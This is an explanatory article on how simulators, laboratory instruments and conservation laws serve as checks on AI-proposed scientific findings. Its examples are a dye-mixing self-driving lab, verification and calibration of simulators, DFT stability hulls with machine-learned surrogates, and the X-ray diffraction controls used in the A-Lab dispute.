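# Simulators, instruments and conservation laws as checks on scientific findings made by AI

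## The experimental loop and the checks it relies on

Artificial intelligence now generates scientific proposals faster than people can judge them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reports that one neural network, GNoME, has proposed 2.2 million crystal structures as candidates for stable materials. Other systems propose drug compounds, equations that fit data, or explanations of why a reaction occurs. A model's confidence in its own proposal is weak evidence, so researchers look for checks that the model does not control. Physics supplies three such checks. A numerical simulator computes what follows from a set of physical equations. A measuring instrument takes a reading from a real sample. A conservation law requires a total, such as mass or energy, to be the same before and after a process.

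The *proposer* is the model or algorithm that puts forward a hypothesis, material, equation or experiment. An *oracle* is a procedure outside the proposer that returns a number or a verdict on the proposal. An oracle can be wrong, and a wrong proposal that it accepts is a *false pass*. Simulators, instruments and conservation laws are *physical oracles* because they rest on physics. A second language model that grades the proposer's work is also an oracle, but not a physical one.

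Proposers and instruments meet in the *self-driving laboratory*, where software chooses the next experiment, automated equipment runs it, and the result informs the next choice. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) gives much the same definition: planning, automated execution and measurement feedback in a closed loop. King traces the design to Eve, a robot that screened compounds for new drugs and used the results to choose what to test next. An *AI scientist* is a broader category, any AI system that carries out one or more stages of research and chooses its own next step within them. (King is stricter, and reserves the name for systems that integrate substantial parts of the whole cycle. Their ancestor, in his account, is an earlier robot, Adam, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them.)

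### One turn of the loop

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple experimental loop. A robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, aiming to make a mixture that absorbs as much light as a target mixture.

The turn begins with a proposal, here a recipe of four volumes. Qin and colleagues tried two proposers. One was Bayesian optimisation, the usual method in self-driving laboratories. It relies on a *surrogate*, a fast learned model that imitates a slower simulator or an experiment. Here the surrogate was three Gaussian processes, one per wavelength of light. These are statistical models that predict the absorbance of an untried recipe and give a margin of uncertainty. The algorithm uses both to find the recipe expected to improve most on the best result so far. It needs initial data, so the first 12 recipes in each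 campaign were random. The other proposer was Claude Opus 5, a large language model from Anthropic, which received the record of earlier recipes and readings, could write and run its own Python code, and then named the next recipe. The researchers labelled the inputs x and the outputs y in its instructions and did not mention colour.

Software then has to translate the proposal into a protocol, the ordered list of actions that the equipment can carry out. King compares this step to compiling a program, which turns an abstract design into commands for one device. The step is easy to underrate because human protocols can be ambiguous. "Overnight" could mean 12 hours or 24, and the difference can leave living cells in different states. For the dyes, the translation is short because every experiment has the same form.

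In the next step, execution, the robot dispenses the four liquids into one well of a plastic plate and mixes them by drawing the liquid up and releasing it several times. A robot told to dispense 100 microlitres may deliver a different volume because its calibration has drifted, a tip has clogged or liquid has evaporated. King therefore wants the record of an experiment to include both the command and the physical outcome.

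A plate reader makes the measurement by passing light through the well at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres and recording absorbance in units of optical density (OD). A tenth of the light gets through at an OD of 1, and a hundredth at an OD of 2. In the interpretation step, the software turns the three readings into something the proposer can use by computing their distance from the three target values. The readings match the targets if they agree to within the instrument's stated accuracy, which for the two longer wavelengths is 1% plus 0.010 OD at densities up to 2. Interpretation is harder in most laboratories. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, says that they often infer the quantity they optimise from raw data instead of measuring it directly. The proposer then receives any mistake in that analysis as if it were a measurement.

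Finally, the system adds the new recipe and its readings to the record, the proposer revises its model, and the next turn starts. Qin and colleagues ran 48 turns per campaign in about four hours, or five minutes a turn, with nobody touching the equipment. Claude matched all three targets, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation matched two, after 21 and 34 mixtures, but not the third. Each proposer had only one attempt at each target, which is too few to rank them.

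Of the three physical oracles, the instrument has the most obvious role in this cycle, because the plate reader's output determines whether a mixture matches. The surrogate also produces numbers about recipes, but it is part of the proposer, so it cannot check the proposer independently.

Researchers can use a simulator before and after an experiment. Beforehand, it can rule out protocols that the equipment could not carry out and estimate what the result should be. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that uses digital twins, computer models of particular physical systems, to simulate experiments and look for hazards before running them. After the experiment, researchers can compare the readings with the simulator's forecast. King cautions that this comparison has limits, because a simulation's output follows from the model, its parameters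 and its starting conditions, and will not include a process that the modeller left out.

A conservation law can also constrain an experiment before it runs or check it afterwards. Qin and colleagues built such a constraint into the proposals by requiring the four volumes to add up to 250 microlitres. In their Bayesian version, the optimiser picks the three dye volumes and water makes up the rest. (Strictly, the conserved quantity is mass, but for dilute dyes in water the volumes add up almost exactly.) After the run, the same total could be checked by weighing the plate. That much coloured water weighs about a quarter of a gram, so a plate that has gained only 0.2 grams is missing a fifth of its liquid, whatever the command log records. King accordingly treats a reading from a balance as stronger evidence of a transfer than the log.

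### Four claims about one well

When a mixture matches its target, a person writing up the result could make at least four claims about it. The plate reader's measurements test some of these claims much better than others.

The *value* claim is that this well has a certain absorbance at three wavelengths, give or take the plate reader's error. The instrument checks this directly, though one reading may not be enough. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) had AI agents search for a good alloy in a simulated laboratory with noisy measurements, and warn that a candidate can look excellent because of one lucky reading. Repeating the measurement guards against this, but not against a plate reader that is out of calibration, which will return the same wrong figure each time.

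Readings at three wavelengths cannot establish the *identity* claim, which is that the liquid in the well is the same liquid as the target. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their method admits metamers, mixtures that agree at the three wavelengths and differ elsewhere in the spectrum. A well made with another brand of yellow might match the target at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres but differ clearly at 500. Readings at more wavelengths would narrow the possibilities, as would a method that separates the dyes and identifies each one.

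*Mechanism* means the physical process that produces a result, as opposed to the value of the result. The textbook account of the dyes is that each absorbs light in proportion to its concentration and that the contributions add up. Claude fitted linear models to the data, but also Hill curves and Michaelis–Menten curves, which biochemists use to describe how molecules bind and how fast enzymes work. No enzymes are at work in the well, so although a Michaelis–Menten curve may still predict the next reading well enough to guide the search, a good match at the end is no evidence that anything in the mixture behaves like an enzyme. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research systems, makes the general point that when language models are used in laboratories, an assay shows whether a result occurred but does not test the model's explanation of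 why.

A mixture's *novelty* depends on what other people have already made, so checking it requires searching papers, patents, databases and, King adds, the information sources available to the model. The plate reader would give the same readings for a first discovery and a copy. The aim in this experiment is to copy targets that the researchers had already mixed and measured themselves.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) draws nearly the same boundary. A self-driving laboratory's record can support the claim that it made or optimised its targets under stated criteria, but claims of novelty or a general mechanism need further evidence. Li calls the slide from a supported claim to a stronger one "claim drift". This risk is practical. Critics of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, questioned both the identity and the novelty of its products, as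 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge in their *Author Correction*.

### Where physical oracles rank among checks

Ding and colleagues rank the checks available to AI research systems in eight tiers, based on soundness (whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true) and resistance to gaming (whether a system can pass without establishing the claim). Proof assistants, which are programs that verify each step of a mathematical proof, are at the top. Executable tests, such as running a program against known answers, come second, and physical oracles third. Below them, in order, are citations to sources, learned reward models and similar proxies, human expert judgment, agreement among several AI agents, and a model's judgment of its own work.

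Physical checks lack the soundness of formal proofs. If a proof assistant accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, and the only remaining doubt is whether it captures what the mathematician meant. With a physical oracle, as Ding and colleagues put it, "Acceptance no longer entails truth", because a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism. They apply the same reasoning to executable tests, so the second and third tiers are close together. Both are much stronger checks than a model's own opinion because the signal is objective and hard to fake without solving the problem. For example, confident phrasing can sway a language model acting as judge but has no effect on the absorbance of a dye.

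The third tier covers both readings from real samples and the output of simulators, even though a simulator contains only the physics that its programmers wrote into it. Ding and colleagues also stress that the ladder grades checks, and that one system can earn several grades at once. In the dye loop, the value claim rests on a third-tier check, while any explanation that Claude offered for the result would rest on an eighth-tier one. They worry that the best-supported claim makes the others seem more credible. Nine of the systems they coded closed the loop, and physical experiment validated only one of those nine.

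### How much a pass is worth

A pass that does not guarantee truth still changes the odds, and where the odds end up depends on how many of the proposals were true to begin with. Take 10,000 proposals of which 1% are true, and an oracle that passes 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. It passes 95 of the 100 true proposals. It also passes 495 of the 9,900 false ones. That makes 590 passes, of which 95, or about 16%, are true. As a formula:

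P(true | pass) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

Five in six passes are false, even though most people would describe the check as 95% accurate. Making the check more sensitive would hardly help. If it passed every true proposal, the share of passes that are correct would rise only to 17%. Cutting the share of false proposals that it passes from 5% to 0.5% would raise that figure to 66%.

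A second check of the same quality does even better if it is independent, meaning that a false proposal that passed the first check still has only a 5% chance of passing the second. Of the 590 survivors, it passes about 90 true proposals and 25 false ones, which raises the share of true ones to about 78%. If the second check instead shares the first one's weaknesses, it might pass 90% of the remaining false proposals and 99% of the true ones. That would leave about 94 true and 446 false proposals, so the share of true ones would be 17%, roughly one percentage point higher than after the first check alone.

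Whether checks are independent therefore depends on how they can go wrong. Two readings from one plate reader share any error in its calibration. King gives more weight to agreement among methods that fail in different ways than to repeated agreement from a single automated pipeline, and notes that separate laboratories with identical software and equipment may share systematic errors. AI checkers can also share errors. Ding and colleagues observe that models with the same training data and blind spots can become more confident and agree more without becoming more correct.

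### What a failed check leaves open

Suppose the proposer predicts an absorbance of 0.80 for a new mixture and the plate reader returns 0.65. The prediction depended on a hypothesis about dyes and on the assumptions that the robot delivered the commanded volumes, the dye stock had not faded, the plate reader was calibrated, and the software matched the reading to the right well. If the hypothesis and those assumptions together imply 0.80, a sound reading of 0.65 shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one. This is the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. An experiment always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions. King adds that the observation may instead be a rare event under a correct model.

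When a hypothesis fails a check, how far to suspect the apparatus depends on how likely the hypothesis was to be true beforehand. In the batch where 1% of proposals are true, 9,405 false ones fail alongside 5 true ones, so nearly every rejection is correct. If the same oracle tests a batch in which 90% are true, such as predictions from a well-tested theory, about a third of the failures are true hypotheses that it has wrongly rejected.

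The remedy is to test the assumptions separately. King recommends positive controls, samples that should produce a known response, to check whether the set-up can detect the effect. Reference materials test the accuracy of the reading, and repeating the experiment on different equipment distinguishes a real effect from an artefact of one machine. For the dyes, that could mean putting a solution of known absorbance in the next well and weighing the plate. Such a quality-control run can be more informative than another test of the hypothesis.

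The design of the software can also narrow the search for the fault. Rowstron and Chadha divided their AI scientist into separate roles, so that one component proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment without altering the plan. When a run fails, they can often tell whether the fault lay in the idea, the choice of experiment or the execution. However, their instruments were simulated, so they did not have to consider physical faults such as a clogged pipette.

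## Numerical simulators as checks

A simulated instrument has no hardware to fail, but its numbers can still be wrong. A simulator takes in a description of a system, solves a set of physical equations for it, and returns quantities that someone could in principle measure. For example, to simulate a metal rod with a heater along its length and both ends in ice water, a program takes in the rod's thermal conductivity, the strength of the heater at each point and the temperature of the ends. It solves an equation that balances the heat entering each part of the rod against the heat leaving it, and returns the temperature along the rod.

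If a thermometer on the real rod disagrees with the output, the code may contain a fault, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus. The cause may also be *discretisation error*. A computer cannot calculate the temperature at infinitely many points, so the program divides the rod into short intervals and solves an approximate equation on that grid. The inputs may be wrong, for example if the handbook's conductivity is for a slightly different alloy. The equation may also leave out some physics. A real rod loses heat from its sides to the air, and without a term for that loss, the predicted temperatures will be too high even if the program solves the equation perfectly.

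Engineers call a check that the program solves its equations correctly *verification*. *Validation* is a comparison of the output with reality.

### Checking the solution

The obstacle to verification is that nobody knows the exact answer to most problems worth simulating. The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by starting from an answer and working out which problem it solves. In suitable units, the equation for the rod is

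−T″(x) = q(x)

where x is the position along the rod, from 0 to 1, T is the temperature above that of the ends, T″ is its second derivative (how sharply the temperature profile curves), and q is the heating. Suppose the tester picks T = sin(πx), which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Differentiating twice shows that the heating must be q = π² sin(πx). The tester gives the program this heating and compares its output with sin(πx).

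The two will not match exactly because of discretisation error, but that error should shrink at a known rate as the grid gets finer. In a second-order method it is proportional to the square of the interval length, so halving the length should cut the error to about a quarter. The standard second-order method gives 1.053 at the middle of the rod with four intervals and 1.013 with eight, so the error falls from 0.053 to 0.013, as expected. If a bug made the heating 1% too strong, the result would settle at 1.01 instead of 1, however fine the grid.

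In a real application the exact answer is unknown, but the tester can still compare grids. Suppose the heating is irregular, and the program gives a peak temperature of 1.08 on a coarse grid and 1.02 on a grid twice as fine. For a second-order method, the coarse error is four times the fine one, so the gap of 0.06 between the results is three times the fine error. The fine error is therefore 0.02, and the exact solution is about 1.00. This is Richardson extrapolation. With a refinement ratio r and a method of order p, the formula is

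exact ≈ fine + (fine − coarse) / (r^p − 1) = 1.02 + (1.02 − 1.08) / (2² − 1) = 1.00

Confirming that the order is 2 takes a third result. If the order is 2, halving the intervals again should give 1.005. If the program returned 0.99 instead, the successive changes would be 0.06 and 0.03, as expected from a first-order method. The extrapolated value would be 0.96, and the tester would have reason to look for a bug or a grid that is still too coarse.

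The figure of 1.00 estimates the exact solution of the equation, which may differ from the temperature of the rod. Both tests use the same equation as the program, so their results don't depend on whether real rods lose heat from their sides. Only measurements on a real rod can reveal the missing heat-loss term. These measurements validate the simulator only within their own *regime*, a range of conditions in which the same physical effects dominate. A rod a few degrees above room temperature radiates little heat and a red-hot one radiates a great deal, so agreement at 30 °C is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate at 900 °C.

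### Tuning a simulator to measurements

Researchers often do not know the inputs precisely, so they adjust them until the output matches the measurements. This adjustment, called *calibration*, can hide missing physics. For example, heat loss from the sides makes the real rod cooler than the equation predicts. Raising the conductivity also makes the simulated rod cooler, so a researcher who tunes the conductivity may get a good match with a value that is too high.

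*Model discrepancy* is the difference between reality and a simulator that remains even with the best parameter values. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave it a term of its own. In the notation of O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a talk on the method, the calibration equation is

zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here zᵢ is the measurement made under conditions xᵢ, η is the simulator's output with parameters θ, εᵢ is measurement error, and δ is the discrepancy, an unknown function of the conditions. Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled δ as a Gaussian process, the same kind of statistical model used as the surrogate in the dye experiment. Calibration can then attribute some of the misfit to the simulator instead of adjusting the parameters to account for all of it. Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated the method with data from a release of radiation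 at Tomsk, in Russia.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) used an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work y to show what can go wrong without the extra term. The simulator leaves out friction, so it is a straight line, y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency before any losses. The true value of β is 0.65, but friction takes a larger share of the effort as x increases, so the real output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

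O'Hagan reports fits of the straight line to noisy measurements of this machine. With 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of β was 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The true value is three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second, so the extra data mainly increased confidence in a wrong answer. With unlimited data, the estimate would settle at 0.565.

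It is hard to tell from the fit that a straight line is wrong. A line with a slope of 0.565 stays within 0.1 of the true output up to an effort of 4, where the output is about 2.2, and O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature. The error grows beyond that range, and at an effort of 6 the line predicts 3.39 when the machine delivers 3.00.

Refitting the simulator on different parts of the data is an easy way to look for this kind of error. With unlimited measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 2, the estimate of β would be 0.605, and between 2 and 6 it would be 0.529. The machine's efficiency before losses is a constant, so an estimate that changes with the range of the data is evidence that the simulator leaves something out.

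Adding the discrepancy term only partly solves the problem. Predictions within the range of the data became accurate, and the uncertainty about β no longer shrank around a wrong value, but the estimate still missed the true value of 0.65 because the data cannot separate the parameter from the discrepancy. A discrepancy of −0.0325x² / (1 + 0.05x) reproduces the real output exactly if β is 0.65, but a different discrepancy does so equally well if β is 0.5. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, for example that the losses vanish at zero effort and grow from there. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only when they built realistic assumptions of this kind into the discrepancy term. Such knowledge about the missing friction is also much of what one would need to add it to the simulator.

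### A worked case: is a crystal stable?

Researchers use the same simulator, *density functional theory* (DFT), to check many AI proposals for new materials. This quantum-mechanical method calculates a material's energy from the positions and types of its atoms. It has taken up to 45% of the computing time on Archer2, a British supercomputer, according to *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023).

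Every electron in a crystal repels every other, so tracking them all exactly would take far too long. DFT instead works with the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. In principle the density determines the exact lowest energy, but the calculation needs a formula, the exchange–correlation functional, whose exact form nobody knows. Most large databases use an approximation called PBE. For a given arrangement of atoms, the program finds the density with the lowest energy and computes the force on each atom. It then moves the atoms and adjusts the size and shape of the repeating cell until the forces vanish. This step is called *relaxation*, and the main output is the energy of the relaxed crystal.

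DFT has the same kinds of error as the rod program. Using too few waves to represent the electrons, or too few sampling points, is equivalent to using a coarse grid. De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, roughly estimate that 3% of the compounds in the main databases have not converged to within 5 millielectronvolts per atom. (A millielectronvolt is a thousandth of an electronvolt, the usual unit of energy for atoms.) More computing time would fix those entries, but it would not fix errors from the approximate functional or from the common shortcut of freezing some electrons of rare-earth atoms in place. De Breuck and colleagues say this shortcut leads to wrong magnetic moments for many compounds.

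Judging whether a crystal is stable requires comparing its energy with the energies of other materials. The first comparison is with the pure elements, which gives the *formation energy*. Suppose element A has an energy of −3.00 eV per atom, element B has −5.00, and the compound AB, which is half of each, has −4.40. The separate elements average −4.00, so the formation energy of AB is −0.40 eV per atom. Because this is negative, AB is more stable than a mixture of the pure elements.

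A crystal's stability also depends on the energies of other compounds. On a graph with composition along the bottom and formation energy up the side, pure A and pure B might sit at zero at the two ends, with AB at −0.40 in the middle. The *convex hull* is the lower boundary of these points, here the lines from A down to AB and from AB back up to B. It shows the lowest energy that atoms can reach at each composition, as one compound or a mixture of two. The *energy above the hull* is the vertical distance from a crystal to this boundary.

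Suppose a proposer suggests two crystal structures for a new compound, A₃B, in which a quarter of the atoms are B. At that composition, the hull lies on the line from A to AB, at −0.20.

| Crystal | Share of B | Formation energy (eV per atom) | Known hull (eV per atom) | Distance from hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | on the hull |
| A₃B, first structure | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.20 | 30 meV above |
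| A₃B, second structure | 0.25 | −0.21 | −0.20 | 10 meV below |
| AB | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.40 | on the hull |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | on the hull |

The first structure is unstable despite its negative formation energy, because four of its atoms could rearrange into two atoms of pure A and two atoms of AB, releasing 0.12 eV, or 30 meV per atom. The second structure lies below the known hull, so it passes the test and becomes a new corner of the hull.

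The second structure may not stay on the hull. If someone later finds a compound A₂B with a formation energy of −0.32, the line from A to A₂B runs through −0.24 at the composition of A₃B. The second structure, at −0.21, is then 30 meV above the hull, although its own energy has not changed. This happens often. De Breuck and colleagues compared about 179,000 candidate crystals with two databases of known competitors, and found that 21.5% were stable against the smaller database but only 12.5% against the larger. About four in ten of the apparent discoveries had passed only because the smaller database was missing competitors, and a better calculation of the candidate alone would not have caught them.

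### The size of the error

A result is more convincing the further the crystal lies below the hull, because DFT databases disagree about formation energies. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, compared the formation energies of the same metallic crystals in three such databases, AFLOW, Alexandria and OQMD. The median difference between two databases was 6 to 8 meV per atom. A minority of large disagreements raised the mean to between 16 and 30 meV, even after Hart and Pursley excluded differences of more than 1 eV. A crystal 10 meV below the hull in one database could therefore easily be above it in another, which is much less likely for a crystal 100 meV below.

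All three databases use PBE, so the disagreements come mostly from numerical settings and other choices in the calculation. With carefully matched settings, different DFT programs agree to about 1 meV per atom on a simpler test that simulates compressing and stretching pure elements. Such agreement is good evidence that the programs solve their equations correctly, but it can't reveal the error in PBE itself, which all three databases share. Detecting that error requires a measurement, such as the heat a real compound gives off when it forms.

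Some shared errors cancel. If PBE makes the energy of AB 40 meV per atom too low and the energy of A₃B 20 meV per atom too low, the distance from A₃B to the hull is still right, because A₃B's composition is halfway between A and AB and the hull there also drops by 20 meV per atom. Errors that vary smoothly with composition therefore affect the predicted stability less than random errors of the same size.

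A perfect functional would still leave a gap between this calculation and a sample in a laboratory, because the usual hull describes perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero. Riebesell and colleagues point out that calculations for large-scale searches often use small repeating cells, which can impose an artificial order on the atoms. In a real sample, the two elements may be scattered at random over the same sites. Random arrangements gain entropy, and at temperature T this lowers their free energy, the quantity that determines stability at a given temperature, by

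−kT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

per atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and x is the share of B. For a quarter B at 1,000 kelvin, this comes to about 48 meV per atom. A random alloy whose energy is 40 meV above that of ordered A₃B could therefore be the stable form in the furnace, even though the ordered crystal wins at absolute zero. The vibrations of the atoms also contribute to the free energy, and the usual hull omits them too.

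Relaxation can also stop at an unstable structure. The forces on the atoms are zero at the bottom of an energy valley, but also at the top of a pass between two valleys, where the slightest push would send the atoms downhill. Calculating the crystal's vibrations would reveal the instability, but Riebesell and colleagues say that researchers often think this takes too much computation for large searches.

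The hull also doesn't show whether anyone can make the crystal. A compound off the hull can last indefinitely, as diamond does at room temperature even though graphite is more stable, while a compound on the hull may form too slowly to be useful. The A-Lab chose its targets from compounds that calculations of this kind placed on or near the hull, but it still had to find out which ones it could make in its furnaces.

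### Replacing the simulator with a surrogate

DFT is too slow to test millions of proposals, so researchers first filter them with a surrogate. The most successful kind is the *machine-learned interatomic potential*, a model that learns from DFT calculations to predict a crystal's energy and the forces on its atoms from their positions. It can relax a crystal as DFT does, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower. (Some of these models predict the forces separately instead of deriving them from the energy, which can make the total energy drift in a long simulation.)

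Matbench Discovery tests how well surrogates predict crystal stability. Each model receives an unrelaxed crystal structure, relaxes it and predicts its energy. The benchmark compares that energy with a convex hull built from DFT calculations to classify the crystal as stable or unstable, then checks the classification against the DFT result. In the test set described by Riebesell and colleagues, 32,942 of the 215,488 crystals (about 15%) are stable according to DFT.

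Surrogates have improved greatly on this test. M3GNet, from 2022, wrongly accepted 18.7% of the unstable crystals, and only 44% of the crystals it accepted were stable. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* imply that eSEN-30M-OAM, from March 2025, wrongly accepted 1.3% of the unstable crystals. Of the crystals it accepted, 92.8% were stable. Progress since then has been slow. DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, the October 2026 model at the top of the Matbench Discovery leaderboard, has an average error of 17 meV per atom, against 18 for eSEN, and 93.1% of the crystals it accepts are stable.

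As in the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, a smaller share of passes are correct when true candidates are rare. If only 1% of 100,000 crystals were stable and eSEN kept its benchmark error rates, about 1,290 of the 2,210 crystals it accepted would be unstable. The actual number could be higher or lower, because the false-positive rate depends on how many unstable candidates lie close to the hull. A search that picks the lowest predicted energies will also tend to collect crystals whose energies the surrogate has underestimated.

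A model with a smaller average energy error can make more of these mistakes. Riebesell and colleagues tested an older model, CGCNN, and CGCNN+P, a variant trained on slightly distorted crystals. The variant reduced the average error from 138 to 113 meV per atom, but it wrongly accepted 19.7% of unstable crystals, compared with 14.3% for the original. More of its predictions were close to the hull, where a small error is enough to change whether a crystal is classified as stable. *FP-DeErr* (2026) likewise reports whether a surrogate and DFT agree on the lowest point of the hull, because average energy error does not directly show this.

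A surrogate's energies may also be slightly offset from those of DFT. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate crystals, therefore uses the same surrogate for the candidates and the hull, so that some of its systematic errors cancel. This helped most when the test counted only crystals within 10 meV of the hull as stable. For one surrogate, ORB, the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted crystals that are stable with the share of stable crystals that are accepted, rose from 0.66 to 0.81 on one dataset. Matbench Discovery keeps the DFT hull because it is meant to test surrogates as a filter before DFT.

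Hart and Pursley examined whether surrogates do as well on calculations from a different source. They tested 14 surrogates on about 1.45 million ordered crystals from AFLOW, nearly all of them metallic compounds, which none of the models had trained on. The best model, eqV2, had an average error of 18.3 meV per atom. After an adjustment for the reference energies of the elements, it agreed with AFLOW about as closely as Alexandria, another DFT database, does. Because eqV2 was trained on DFT calculations, however, it reproduces the errors of PBE, so a finding that passes both eqV2 and DFT has much weaker support than one that passes two independent checks.

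The same study shows how a test's starting point can distort a ranking. In its first results, eqV2 led the runner-up, eSEN, by 7 meV per atom. Every model started from a crystal that DFT had already relaxed, and eqV2 barely moved the atoms, while the others shifted them and added error. When Hart and Pursley compared the models on identical geometries, the lead shrank to 0.4 meV per atom.

A surrogate, like a calibrated simulator, can fail outside the regime of its data. De Breuck and colleagues tested five published surrogates on compressed crystals. At 25 gigapascals, about 250,000 times atmospheric pressure, all five had errors between 56 and 68 meV per atom. At 150 gigapascals, their errors ranged from about 400 to 5,000 meV per atom. Four of the surrogates had trained only on a dataset called MatPES. Of those four, TensorNet was the most accurate at normal pressure, but at 150 gigapascals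 it was the least accurate of all five. Its simulated crystals collapsed at that pressure, and their volumes were wrong by 31%, although the starting structures were within about 2% of the correct volume.

De Breuck and colleagues then trained their own model, Tuga-FF, on data that included crystals under pressure. Its average error was 13.6 meV per atom at normal pressure and 21 meV at 150 gigapascals.

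## Instruments as checks, and the dispute over the A-Lab's materials

A simulator and a surrogate trained on it can share the same wrong physics, whereas an instrument responds to whatever is in the sample. Its reading must still go through several steps before it supports a claim. Suppose a robot bakes magnesium oxide and nickel oxide together to make the compound Mg₃NiO₄, and an X-ray diffractometer examines the product.

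The sample is a thin layer of powder, which may not represent everything in the crucible. The signal is the number of X-ray photons that a detector counts at each angle. Software turns the counts into processed data by subtracting a background, finding the peaks, matching them to known or predicted crystals and estimating how much of each the powder contains. The claim that the robot made Mg₃NiO₄ depends on all these steps. It can be false even if the detector counted every photon correctly, because the software may have matched the peaks to the wrong crystal.

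### What the usual controls rule out

The plate reader from the dye experiment is a simple way to show the standard controls. A *blank* contains everything except the substance of interest, so here it is a well of plain water. If the blank reads 0.040 OD, the water and the plastic add 0.040 to every other reading, and a chemist who skipped the blank would count that as dye.

A *calibration standard* is a sample whose true value the chemist knows. If a solution with 10 milligrams of dye per litre reads 0.240 OD, each milligram per litre adds 0.020 OD to the blank's reading. The chemist measures standards at several concentrations to check whether that ratio holds across the range. This rules out a scale that has drifted or flattens at high concentrations, but not a contaminant in the sample that absorbs the same light as the dye.

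The errors that *replicates* reveal depend on which steps the chemist repeats. Reading one well five times reveals the noise in the plate reader, while filling five wells separately and reading each also reveals the pipetting error. If those five wells scatter with a standard deviation of 0.006 OD, their average is uncertain by 0.006/√5, or about 0.003 OD. No number of replicates will expose a mistake that they all share, such as a mislabelled bottle of dye.

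The *detection limit* is the smallest amount that the instrument can distinguish from none. A common rule puts it three standard deviations above the average blank. If repeated blanks average 0.040 OD with a standard deviation of 0.003 OD, the limit is 0.049 OD, or 0.45 milligrams of dye per litre. A reading of 0.045 OD is below the limit, so it does not show whether the well contains dye.

Diffraction has equivalents of all these controls. A silicon powder with accurately known atomic spacings tests the angle scale, an empty holder shows which peaks come from the holder, and a second portion of the product shows whether the first was typical. The peaks of a crystal that makes up only 1% of a powder may be lost in the noise. The range of the scan also limits what it can detect. One of the A-Lab's targets, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, differs from a known compound mainly by a peak at 9.3°. *Challenges in High-Throughput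 Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

### Powder X-ray diffraction

The atoms in a crystal form a pattern that repeats in three dimensions, and the block that repeats is called the *unit cell*. The atoms lie on sets of parallel planes, with a fixed distance d between one plane and the next. When X-rays of wavelength λ strike the planes at an angle θ, the waves that reflect from one plane travel 2d sin θ further than the waves that reflect from the plane above. They reinforce each other if this extra distance is a whole number n of wavelengths, which is Bragg's law:

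nλ = 2d sin θ

At other angles, the reflections from many successive planes cancel. The grains in a powder point in all directions, so for each set of planes some grains lie at the right angle, and the detector records a peak there. Diffractometers report the angle as 2θ, the total change in the beam's direction.

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the rock-salt structure. The unit cell is a cube with metal atoms at its corners and face centres, and oxygen atoms between them. In the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ sample the cube was 4.203 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). X-rays from a copper source have a wavelength of 1.541 ångströms, so planes half a cell apart give a peak at 43.0°, and planes a full cell apart would give one at 21.1°.

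The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms it contains and where. To identify a powder, software compares the measured peaks with those of candidate crystals. The candidates may come from databases of experimental structures, such as the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), or from calculations. If the right crystal is not among them, the software can only return a wrong one or none. Even a complete list might not be enough, because a powder pattern reduces a three-dimensional structure to a single row of peaks, and different structures can produce the same row.

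### Fitting the whole pattern

*Rietveld refinement* tests a candidate structure against the whole pattern instead of just the peak positions. The software starts from a proposed structure, or from several if the powder may contain more than one *phase*, meaning a material with its own crystal structure. It calculates the count expected at every angle, then adjusts the cell dimensions, peak widths, background, amount of each phase and sometimes the atomic positions until the calculated curve fits the measured one as closely as possible. The result is the best-fitting version of the structure the user supplied, and that structure may be wrong.

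The usual measure of the fit is the weighted profile residual:

Rwp = √[ Σ wᵢ (yᵢ,obs − yᵢ,calc)² / Σ wᵢ yᵢ,obs² ]

Here yᵢ,obs and yᵢ,calc are the measured and calculated counts at angle i, and the weight wᵢ is 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the uncertainty in the measured count. A perfect fit has an Rwp of zero. For photon counts, σᵢ² is roughly equal to the count, so the bottom of the fraction is the total number of counts.

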